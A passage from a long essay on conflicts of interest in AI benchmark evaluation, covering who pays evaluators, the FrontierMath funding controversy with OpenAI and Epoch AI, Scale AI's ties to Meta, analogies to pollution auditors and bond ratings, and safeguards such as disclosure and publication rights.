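Formal conditions exclude people as well. BioDisclose plans to ask applicants for their institution and data storage plans. A university group can easily supply these, but an independent researcher or a small charity may not be able to. A licence fee has the same effect where there is no research tier.

Where evaluators are based matters even when access is nominally open. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 AI evaluation projects concerned with Africa and three joint tests by the international network of government institutes. The institutes that led each joint test also ran the models. Kenya's institute, the only African member, began by annotating data and later designed tasks on fraud and phishing, but the published reports don't record it running any models. Among the 12 projects, those that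 designed their own tests without controlling the computing, funding and model access achieved at most partial independence.

Some of the barriers are financial. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources. Providers price their models in US dollars, and speakers of less common languages pay more for the same useful output. The people facing these barriers are also the best placed to notice when a grading rule misjudges a response in Kiswahili, so excluding them makes the validity check worse for everyone in their region who relies on the benchmark.

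Publishing responses and grades would help these researchers more than publishing the items alone, because they could then recompute a score on an ordinary laptop without paying to query a model. For material too dangerous to publish, an evaluator could pay reviewers and let them run tests on its equipment. Adan and colleagues would count that as only partial independence if the evaluator could withdraw the equipment at any time, so the agreement should guarantee access until the review is finished and published.

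## How payment can influence an evaluator

An evaluator that withholds its test items is harder to check, and one that takes money from the developers it grades has a reason to please them. Evaluators often do both, because they can sell restricted access, but an evaluator can do either without the other.

### Secrecy without payment and payment without secrecy

| Arrangement | Example | Does payment create a conflict? | What outsiders can check |
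|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted, no money from developers | NIST's face recognition tests | No | The published method and reports |
| Restricted, developers pay | Vals AI's licensed validation set, if the licensee's model is also in the rankings | Yes | An open sample |
| Open, a developer pays | SWE-bench Verified | Yes | Every item and grading rule |
| Open, independent money | A benchmark that a university builds with a public grant and releases in full | No | Everything |

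Publishing benchmark items lets other people look for the effects of a conflict of interest, though it doesn't remove the conflict. When OpenAI chose the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, it could have kept the ones that suited its own models. The discarded tasks were public too, so anyone could run rival systems on them and see whether the selection had favoured OpenAI. If an evaluator made a similar selection from a private dataset, outsiders couldn't run that test.

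An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on developers. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, points out that developers can boost an evaluator's findings by giving it access to their models and featuring its results in their system cards. A university group that wants to test the next model early has some reason not to embarrass its developer. The pressure can also favour alarming results. Leicht argues that developers have used somewhat alarming findings to their own advantage, and a report that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model's capabilities.

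Keeping a benchmark's contents secret has effects regardless of who pays the evaluator. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six developers, one evaluator and 51 groups of customers. Over 40 rounds, the developers learned from their scores what each benchmark rewarded and could direct their spending towards it. When the evaluator hid the items and their weights, scores were closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast, and some of the result follows from its setup.

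### What evaluators sell

Money can influence a score without anyone falsifying a grade. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 responses in the smoke-alarm benchmark are borderline, and the grader normally passes half of them. If it passed 40 for a paying client, the client's score would rise from 91.2% to 92.2%. The sampling margin is about 1.8 points, so the extra point would attract no attention. Someone who regraded the 60 borderline responses blind would still have trouble proving favouritism from so few.

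Grading is only one of the decisions at risk, and different kinds of income put pressure on different ones.

An evaluator that licenses practice items to developers can please them by making those items very similar to the hidden ones. It might also delay replacing a stale hidden set, because a new one would make the practice items it has already sold less useful.

A developer that commissions a benchmark can influence the subject and difficulty, and may ask to see the items before its rivals do. OpenAI's contract with Epoch AI for FrontierMath is the best-known example.

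Members and sponsors who pay an evaluator may also sit on the committee that writes its rules. Employees of AI companies help MLCommons develop AILuminate, and sponsors could have their systems included in its first results. Members could press for a narrower definition of a hazard, a more generous grade boundary or an easier way to decline publication. If MLCommons raised its limit for "Excellent" from 0.1% to 0.2% violating responses, a system with a true violation rate of 0.15% would usually qualify, and every grade would still be correct under the new limit.

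Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* is a sales page for private testing by a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Gray Swan offers developers comparisons of a model with its earlier versions and with rival models, along with transcripts and severity judgements that they can cite in their own documents. Payment could influence the severity judgements, and also the timing of the work, since a client with a launch date wants the testing finished by then. A client that can choose which findings to cite also controls much of what the public sees.

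**Investment.** In August 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it had invested in Vals AI. *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that Vals AI limits the number of runs on its private test sets, which protects them from leaks and gaming. But investors expect revenue to grow, and an evaluator could earn more by selling more runs. An investor that also owns shares in AI developers has an interest in which models the evaluator ranks and how well they do. Vals AI's *About Vals* describes the company as "the independent evaluator of artificial intelligence" but doesn't say how much of its income comes from the developers it ranks.

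**Training data and defences.** Gray Swan also sells safety training that alters a model's internal parameters. It benefits if a benchmark makes models look unsafe before the sale and if the treated model does well afterwards. This could most obviously affect the choice of test items, because the company could concentrate on the kinds of attack its product stops. Combining the two businesses makes sense because people who build defences know a lot about attacks, and nothing on the page suggests that Gray Swan has skewed a test. But readers of its benchmark results would want to know which models had received its training.

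### Developers and buyers as customers

Evaluators tend to have an incentive to be accurate when buyers pay them, but can have an incentive to be lenient when developers do. A school choosing a chatbot wants to know about its failures before signing a contract. If the school pays for a test that is too lenient, it is harmed by the failures the test missed and has no reason to hire the evaluator again. A developer that pays for the same test can lose sales if the result is accurate.

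Buyers aren't always neutral. A manager who has already chosen a system may want a test that justifies the choice. A bank that pays for a benchmark will want banking tasks in it, which makes the score more useful to banks and less useful to everyone else. A buyer may also be a model developer, as Google would be if it licensed a dataset to choose between other companies' coding tools. If an evaluator reports only "enterprise revenue", readers can't tell what kind of pressure it is under.

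The larger problem is that buyers may not pay enough. Once one school has the results, others can use them for free. Esposito and Zhang (2026) model this in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. Society gains V(B) from a benchmark of validity B, but a private producer can charge for only a fraction α of that value. Ideally for society, the producer would spend on validity until another dollar added only a dollar to V, but it stops earlier, when another dollar adds only a dollar to αV. If, for example, value grows with the square root of spending, a producer that captures half the value will spend a quarter of the ideal amount.

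The model assumes that producers care only about income. Universities and many non-profits don't, but they still need donors or grants. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for this work unpredictable and too small to support a system that can grow. Developers have money and an immediate use for the tests, so an evaluator short of funds will find it hard to turn them away.

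### The case against evaluators that sell training data

The most detailed argument about payment and private AI benchmarks comes from Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*. It concerns general capability, and in outline it runs as follows:

1. Public test items leak into training data and developers tune their models to them, so private tests have become more attractive.
2. Some companies that run private tests also sell training data to the developers they rank.
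3. A high ranking helps a developer to win customers and investors, so developers have a reason to spend money to get one.
4. A company that sells data to a developer therefore has an incentive to design tests that show off that developer's strengths.
5. Even if the company acts in good faith, its clients' models will have an advantage when the same people, or similar prompts, contribute to both the training data and the test.

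They conclude that companies should separate training from evaluation and disclose their financial ties.

Bansal and Maini's main example is Scale AI, which sells training data and runs the SEAL leaderboards on private test sets. They reproduce a web page that lists OpenAI and Cohere as Scale's customers, and Scale ranked models from both. This shows that Scale evaluated its own customers' models, but not that it favoured them, and Bansal and Maini say they saw no such effect in the SEAL rankings of the time. Maini also has a stake in the subject, since he lists an affiliation with DatologyAI, a company that curates training data.

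The claim that selling data leads a company to favour its clients needs more support. A company that sells to most of the leading developers can't favour all of them over one another, and a client that noticed a rival's advantage could take its business elsewhere. The company has a stronger incentive to favour its clients over developers that buy nothing, which are often the smaller ones. It could do so without falsifying anything, by changing the mix of test items. Suppose a client's model passes 95% of household-advice items and 85% of medical ones, and another developer's model does the reverse. With equal numbers of each item, both score 90%. With 60% household items, the client's model scores 91% and the other 89%. If the items are private, outsiders may never learn the proportions.

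Bansal and Maini tested only the claim about good faith. They used two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to play the expert raters at two rival data companies. Each model answered the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers then trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers (model A) and another copy on Claude's (model B). Both copies answered 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which copy's answer to each query was better.

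| Judge | Preferred model A | Preferred model B | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) | A by 7 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) | B by 81 points |

The two judges saw the same answers, but their support for model B differed by almost 12 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. On Chatbot Arena's rating scale, one judge's results would place the models roughly equal, while the other's would put B well ahead.

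The experiment can't show which judge was biased. If people would generally choose B 61% of the time, GPT-4o favoured its own student model and Claude was accurate. If they would split evenly, Claude favoured its own student model and GPT-4o was accurate. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. The difference comes from the formula, though they suggest it may reflect how the judges work. With two models and the same number of comparisons, the judges must disagree by the same 93 answers in both calculations, and only the denominators differ.

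The result is most relevant to a company that generates training data with a language model and then uses the same model as a grader. A company that employs hundreds of human raters won't have one consistent taste, but in a safety benchmark, shared guidelines could have a similar effect. If a company trains its raters to expect warnings in every answer about smoke alarms, and sells training data full of such warnings, its clients' models will satisfy its graders more often than an equally safe model that gives the same advice without them. Payment matters here because it is the reason one company both supplies the data and grades the models, even though no one favors a client for money.

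Bansal and Maini first published their argument in November 2024. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. This is a much closer tie than a data contract, because a customer can take its business elsewhere, while Scale has a lasting interest in the goodwill of its largest outside owner. Meta has an interest in both its models' rankings and the value of Scale's shares. These interests could conflict, because a leaderboard would be worth less if buyers suspected it of favouring Meta.

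Scale still ranks Meta's models. In the SWE-bench Pro scores that Morph copied in September 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.4 points on the commercial set, whose code only Scale can see. It also led GPT-5.4 by 2.4 points on the public set. Anyone with access to the models can rerun the public tasks, so the public lead offers some reassurance about the commercial one. Both leads could be due to chance, and neither is evidence of bias. However, outsiders can't check whether Scale chose the private codebases to suit Meta.

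### Who pays for the evaluations that developers cite

The pattern of funding is harder to see across the field than at a single company like Scale. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) maps every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for leading models to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, or about 353. Around 166 were run by others, a little over two for each card.

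The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some developers fund organisations that help evaluate their models. The money comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Researchers found that funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be if allocated by chance.

The largest conflict of interest in these figures arises when a developer tests its own model, because the organisation with the most to lose from a bad result chooses the items, grades the responses and decides what to publish. An outside evaluator paid by the developer may still be an improvement on self-testing.

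A foundation has no product to protect, but if a few foundations fund most of the independent work, their views about which dangers matter will influence which benchmarks exist. An evaluator that depends on a funder worried about biological weapons, for example, may never test models on household advice. Such funding affects what evaluators test much more than how they grade any one model.

The map covers only what developers chose to cite and what funders and evaluators chose to disclose. A developer that paid for a test and disliked the result might leave it out of the card, so the map could miss the cases that matter most. The map also counts relationships without measuring their effects. Finding out whether developer-funded evaluators are more lenient would require comparing their results with those of independent evaluators on the same models.

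Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe the same dependence from the evaluators' side. Most outside evaluations happen when a developer agrees to them or commissions and pays for them, and either way the developer controls the terms. The authors argue that an evaluator competing for repeat business has an incentive to be lenient. Several of them work for evaluation organisations that could gain from the publicly mandated funding they propose, but other industries provide direct evidence for their argument about repeat business.

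### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment. The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons of the year and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of 473 factories, picked at random (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

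For those factories, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements. Other factories paid 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit cost. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

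Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. Auditors in the new scheme were 23 percentage points less likely to report falsely, a fall of about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), and the difference held when the researchers compared the same firm's work in the two groups, so the new scheme didn't simply attract more honest auditors. Factories in the new scheme also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories accounted for most of the reduction.

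The old rules didn't stop the misreporting while factories chose and paid their auditors. Those rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar an auditor for false reports.

The experiment changed four things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from removing the factory's control over payment. The repeat visits alone might have helped a good deal, although Duflo and colleagues argue that checks would be weak as long as auditors still gained from a reputation for leniency. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped separately. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

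AI evaluation differs from the Gujarati factory audits in three ways that affect the comparison. Experts often dispute a safety grade, whereas an engineer can measure smoke from the same chimney a week later and get a number that both sides accept. This leaves more room in AI evaluation for honest error and for hiding a favour. Rivals and journalists look at published benchmark scores, while the auditors' reports went to a regulator that mostly filed them unread. The factories also had to be audited, but most AI developers can avoid an unwelcome evaluator by not being tested. The 29% figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how often AI evaluators skew their results. The audits are still relevant because the same auditors reported differently when the arrangements for paying and checking them changed.

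### Bond ratings after 1974

A bond rating is like a benchmark grade because it is a published judgement about a product that buyers can't easily assess. Rating agencies once charged the investors who used the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) explains that Standard and Poor's (S&P) made the same change in 1974. For the four years in between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

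Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began to charge issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Because the comparison used the same bonds, a shift to safer bonds or a change in the economy that affected both agencies equally would not explain why the difference disappeared.

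S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict was greater, which Jiang and colleagues measured by a higher expected fee or a lower credit quality. That makes other explanations less likely. If S&P had merely adopted a more generous method in 1974, ratings for safe, low-fee bonds would probably have risen too.

The study doesn't show that the new ratings were wrong. S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid, since an investor who loses money on a highly rated bond complains more loudly than one who missed a good opportunity. Checking this would require knowing how many of the bonds later defaulted. The study also covers only one change at one company half a century ago. But other research also suggests that ratings depend on who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, gave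 the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

A lenient safety grade for a chatbot could go undetected for longer than a lenient bond rating, because bond defaults are public and harm from a chatbot is much harder to see. Developers can also sell a chatbot without any outside grade, whereas issuers usually need a rating to sell their bonds. A paying client is therefore more valuable to an AI evaluator than to a rating agency, because the client could stop buying evaluations altogether.

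### Reputation and the number of customers

*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings, notes that several papers, including the one by Jiang and colleagues, had found that who pays affects the level of ratings. It also sets out the rating agencies' argument that they depend on their reputation, so no client's fee is worth the loss of public trust. The same argument is the usual reply to concerns about paid evaluators.

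Reputation restrains an evaluator if someone is likely to catch it being lenient. Suppose one developer pays an evaluator $1 million a year, other clients pay $5 million, and an accurate but harsh report has a 20% chance of driving the developer away. That report would cost the evaluator $200,000 a year on average. If exposure would cost it all its other business, leniency makes financial sense only when the chance of exposure is below 4%. The chance could easily be higher than that if test items and responses are public, because anyone can regrade a sample, but it could be lower if they are private. This calculation assumes the evaluator cares only about money, but most evaluators employ people who also care about getting the answer right.

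Having many customers also weakens the incentive to be lenient. If the same $6 million came from 24 equal clients, a harsh report on one of them would cost $50,000 on average, and leniency would be profitable only if the chance of exposure was below 1%. Clients also watch each other, and a developer would have good reason to complain if a rival got an easy grade.

Having many clients may not keep an evaluator independent, because the clients may all want the same thing. Developers compete for the top rank, but they all benefit from a benchmark that makes every product look safe. None would object to a generous grade boundary that applied to everyone, or to a hazard being left out of the benchmark. The rating agencies had many issuers as clients, and the auditors in Gujarat could take on up to 15 factories per team.

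*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that only a few developers take part in outside assessments, all of them by choice, and that the private evaluators are a small number of specialised organisations. Each evaluator has some bargaining power, because a dissatisfied developer has few others to try. But evaluators also have few potential customers, which weakens their position because losing one could remove a large part of an evaluator's income.

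It also matters whether an evaluator's reputation is with buyers or with clients. Buyers want an accurate evaluator, while clients may prefer one that is easy to work with. In Gujarat, an auditor known for leniency could expect more business. Owners can also influence how much weight an evaluator gives its reputation. Former employees told the US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis that Moody's had put revenue and market share ahead of its reputation after it became a publicly traded company. Moody's and S&P are both paid by the companies they rate, but Vals AI's investors cite them as examples of the trusted scorekeeper that AI needs.

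## The FrontierMath case

FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not safety, but it is a useful case because outsiders know who paid for it, who owns it, who could see the problems and what the contract kept secret. Such details of a deal between an evaluator and a developer seldom become public, and most of these did so only after a contractor complained.

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath matters mainly because it bought early access to the problems and, for some weeks, silence about who had paid. Biased grading is a smaller concern because a system submits a short Python function that returns its answer and Epoch AI's software checks that answer, which leaves few borderline responses on which a grader could favour a client.

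### The contract and the order of events

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded a pilot of the benchmark. For the full version, Epoch AI approached several possible funders and settled on OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and contributed money and technical expertise. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems.

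Epoch AI announced FrontierMath and published a paper about it in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. It had asked beforehand for the permission it needed to name OpenAI, but OpenAI agreed only in time for the unveiling of its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 25.2% on the benchmark, when no earlier model had scored more than 2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI updated its paper with a line thanking OpenAI for its support. The line didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could read them.

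In January 2025 one of Epoch AI's contractors complained online that the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Fortune (2025) reports the apology that followed from Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, who acknowledged that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions. A few days later Epoch AI published its clarification, which sets out these terms:

- OpenAI owns the problems, including the held-out ones.
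- OpenAI receives the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a held-out set of 50.
- Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch AI can't show the problems or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

The freedom to publish was valuable and went beyond what OpenAI's published supplier agreement allows. But the ban on sharing meant that Epoch AI would rank OpenAI's rivals on problems that only OpenAI had been able to study.

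### Where the accounts differ

Besiroglu at first blamed the contract for the silence. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) quotes him as saying that Epoch AI couldn't disclose the partnership until around o3's launch. According to the later clarification, Epoch AI needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly, but nothing in the agreement stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for their work. The later statement deserves more weight, partly because it corrects the record in a way that reflects poorly on Epoch AI.

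The accounts of the held-out set also changed. In his apology, Besiroglu said that OpenAI hadn't seen the set and that it allowed Epoch AI to verify results independently. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that Epoch AI was still developing it, and the clarification says that Epoch AI was "finalizing" it. So the set wasn't ready when Besiroglu cited it as a safeguard, or when OpenAI announced o3's score a month earlier.

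Epoch AI planned to give OpenAI the 50 questions in the finished set and withhold only the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the messaging muddled and argued that Epoch AI would only be going through the motions. He had a point, because a company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to answer them. Each problem takes a specialist hours or days, so all 50 might take a few months of work. The company could also write training problems on the same topics.

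Withholding the solutions still prevents OpenAI from training on the official answers by accident and makes it much harder for OpenAI to score its own experiments on those problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI paid anyone to solve them.

The agreement on training was only verbal. According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's clarification doesn't mention this promise. As Besiroglu described it, the promise covered only training, so OpenAI could have tested many versions of a model on the problems and kept the best one without breaking the promise. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, went further and said publicly that the company hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. Outsiders can't check his statement, which would otherwise settle the matter.

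### Epoch AI's test of o3

Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI published its own o3 results on 18 April 2025. The released model scored about 10%, far below the figure from December. Epoch AI's results and methods page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, gives three possible reasons for differences between its results and OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that lets a model run code and make repeated attempts) or let the model compute for longer. OpenAI also used an early version of the problem set with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used the 290 private problems in a later version.

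The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers, while 25.2% on 180 is about 45. Even if all 29 had been among OpenAI's 180, o3 would have scored only 16% on that set. Unless Epoch AI had dropped many of the 180 from the later version, the model or the computing it used must have differed too. OpenAI had said in December that its figure came from internal runs with aggressive computing settings. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports OpenAI's explanation that o3 was "tuned for speed".

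Many readers took the lower score as a sign that OpenAI had exaggerated, and they could reasonably complain that OpenAI advertised a result customers couldn't get from the product they later received. But the gap isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch AI published a count in 2026 showing that OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems. A model that had memorised all those solutions would have scored about 80%, not 10%.

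The 10% result therefore makes wholesale memorisation in the released model very unlikely. It can't rule out a smaller benefit, such as choosing between model versions by their FrontierMath scores. The test that Glazer had said Epoch AI needed before it could vouch for OpenAI's claim was also meant to use held-out problems, whereas the 10% covers the whole private set.

### Tier 4 and the held-out scores

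OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, an expansion of 50 research-level problems that mathematicians would finish at a 2025 symposium. This time, Epoch AI told prospective participants on the symposium's web page that OpenAI was paying and would have access to everything except a held-out part.

Epoch AI also protected the held-out problems better. It made two of the 50 problems public, gave OpenAI 28 others with their solutions, and withheld both the questions and the solutions for the remaining 20.

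Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the full division of the benchmark as of early 2026 and the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on each part.

| Private problems | Number | Does OpenAI have the questions? | Does it have the solutions? | GPT-5.4 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, shared | 237 | Yes | Yes | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Yes | No | 42% |
| Tier 4, shared | 28 | Yes | Yes | 25% |
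| Tier 4, held out | 20 | No | No | 55% |

On Tiers 1–3, the model scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, as one would expect if access had helped, but the 95% margin of error on that gap is about 15 points. On Tier 4, the model did much better on the problems OpenAI had never received. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

Earlier OpenAI models showed the same pattern on Tier 4. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 shared problems and 10 of the 20 held-out ones, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. If the two groups were equally hard, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of which were held out.

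These three results don't independently confirm one another, because the models are related and were tested on the same 48 problems. The simplest explanation is that the held-out problems are easier. If so, the difference in difficulty could hide a modest benefit from OpenAI's access, and the comparison can't rule one out. Epoch AI could test whether the held-out problems are easier by checking how Anthropic's and Google's models do on the same two groups. All of the scores above predate June 2026, when Epoch AI fixed 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven.

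None of these comparisons can show whether o3's original 25.2% was sound. They concern later models and, for the most part, later problems.

### What Epoch AI discloses and sells now

On the results page for the corrected benchmark, Epoch AI states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it, and links to a longer conflict-of-interest statement. Those are the two main facts that readers lacked in November 2024. The notice doesn't give the size of the subset, which readers need to judge how much the access could matter. Epoch AI gave the exact numbers with GPT-5.4's scores, and printing them beside every OpenAI result would help. They also need updating because the June corrections removed problems from both sets.

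xAI, another developer that Epoch AI ranks, paid for a test of its Grok 4 model on Tier 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI disclosed the payment, signed no NDA, and published a score of 2%. The arrangement shows that an evaluator can take a developer's money without agreeing to secrecy, though one unflattering result can't prove that Epoch AI is immune to pressure.

The arrangement for Epoch AI's newer benchmark, Open Problems, departs further from the original contract. The benchmark consists of unsolved mathematical questions, each with a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution works. A grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the pilot. Epoch AI announced the pilot in *FrontierMath*, where it offers the verifiers for a fee and promises to grant access uniformly and never exclusively. If a verifier accepts a solution, the buyer has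 to tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed the problem.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that the organization alone owns Open Problems and that any party can buy access to the verifiers. OpenAI was the only buyer when the full version launched in July 2026, so Epoch AI was still earning money from a developer whose models it tests, and the conflict of interest remains.

The tool OpenAI pays for is much less troubling, though, because it contains no answers to memorise and rivals can buy it too. A buyer could still look for faults in a verifier and submit something that passes without solving the problem. To guard against this, Epoch AI has a mathematician confirm each solution before adding it to the headline chart.

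### The defence and the complaint

Epoch AI had a conflict of interest from the start, because it was ranking models for the public while OpenAI, which developed some of those models, paid for FrontierMath, owned it and could read most of it. Epoch AI also told the public and many of its contributors about this arrangement too late. It admits the facts behind both criticisms. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems or that its access distorted any published score.

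In its defence, Epoch AI says that building hard, high-quality tests takes substantial resources and that it had looked for other funders. That is plausible, since it had to pay specialists to write and check hundreds of problems. It also kept the right to publish results for any model, and within four months of o3's announcement it used that right to report a much lower score than OpenAI had advertised. An evaluator trying to please OpenAI would have had good reason not to run that test.

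This defence doesn't answer the contributors' complaint, which would stand even if every score were accurate. They had signed NDAs to keep their problems confidential. The contractor who complained said that Epoch AI had also told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them in shared online editors, and that most contributors believed only Epoch AI would use their work. Some mathematicians might be glad to help measure AI but unwilling to help a particular company improve it, and they couldn't make that choice without knowing who would receive the problems. Besiroglu conceded that the contributors "deserved to know who might have access to their work".

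### The clause that would have mattered most

Critics called for a written ban on training, which would have been better than a verbal promise. It should also have covered using scores to choose between versions of a model. But Epoch AI could not inspect OpenAI's training data, so a written ban would have helped mainly if a whistleblower had come forward.

A held-out set that OpenAI had never seen would have done more if Epoch AI had finished it before o3's announcement, because Epoch AI could then have tested the model itself before anyone relied on the result. With only 50 problems, though, the test would probably have shown that a score of 25% was inflated if the model's real ability was close to 5%, but it could easily have failed to show this if the real ability was 15%.

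The most valuable change would have been giving Epoch AI the right to name OpenAI and describe its access from the first day. The mathematicians could then have refused the work or asked for different terms. In December, readers would have known that OpenAI was reporting its own score on a benchmark it owned. Critics could have demanded a proper held-out set before the o3 result instead of a month after it.

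OpenAI might have refused such a clause in 2024 and funded someone else. But that December it let Epoch AI name it as a funder, and Epoch AI told the Tier 4 mathematicians about OpenAI's funding before they took part, so insisting on the clause may not have been very risky. Even under the contract it signed, Epoch AI could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying, and some of them would surely have asked which one.

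## Rules that limit a payer's influence

Few evaluators can operate without developers' money, so most proposals for protecting evaluators' independence try to limit the influence developers gain by paying. Some of the safeguards below come from evaluators' own rules and others from plans for regulating AI audits. Outsiders can easily verify only a few of them and must take the rest largely on trust.

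### Disclosing the money and the access

Disclosure lets readers take a conflict of interest into account when they use a score. It also lets contributors decline to help, a choice that many of FrontierMath's mathematicians didn't have. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, says in every public report whether it accepted funding for the work. In its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, it also promises to state in future reports which of its evaluations are private, shared with collaborators or public.

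The size of a payment matters as much as its source. A $50,000 fee is 1% of the income of an evaluator that earns $5 million, but half the income of one that earns $100,000. Readers also need to know what the developer received, with numbers and dates, because "early access to some items" could mean ten items or ten thousand. The AAIMES Network of government evaluators recommends sharing as much as possible by default, with enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits. A developer's earlier access to the items is one of those limits.

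Even complete disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and readers seldom know how far to discount the score. They can check an evaluator's disclosure statement against developers' system cards and any accounts the evaluator publishes. But if the evaluator and the developer both omit a payment, it will probably become public only if an insider complains.

### Fees that don't depend on the result

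SecureBio never accepts funding that is contingent on its results. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments for free. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid paying evaluators more for finding more failures, since that would give them a reason to exaggerate.

Such rules prevent a developer from buying a good score directly, but the evaluator may still be lenient to win repeat business, as Gujarat's pollution auditors had reason to be. A multi-year contract that the developer can't cancel over a bad result could reduce this pressure. The evaluator could also collect the whole fee before testing starts, so that the developer can't withhold part of it in a dispute over the report.

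Outsiders can verify the rule only by reading the payment clause, which evaluators could publish even if they keep the price confidential.

### The right to publish

A guaranteed right to publish stops a developer from suppressing an unwelcome finding. SecureBio controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers can review them before publication and point out confidential business information, but they can't have a result removed to hide poor performance. When SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that readers don't have to rely on the developer's summary.

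Scale AI's *first independent model evaluator for the USAISI* describes a much weaker arrangement with the US government's AI Safety Institute. Developers could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute, so they could keep poor results private.

Publication rights are also in dispute at the largest developers. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with privileges like those of employees. According to Kalkar and colleagues, disagreements over publishing the findings already threaten those evaluators' independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over evaluators' notes and records could also threaten it. An evaluator that had to leave its notes behind would struggle to defend a critical report, even if it had a clear right to publish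 one.

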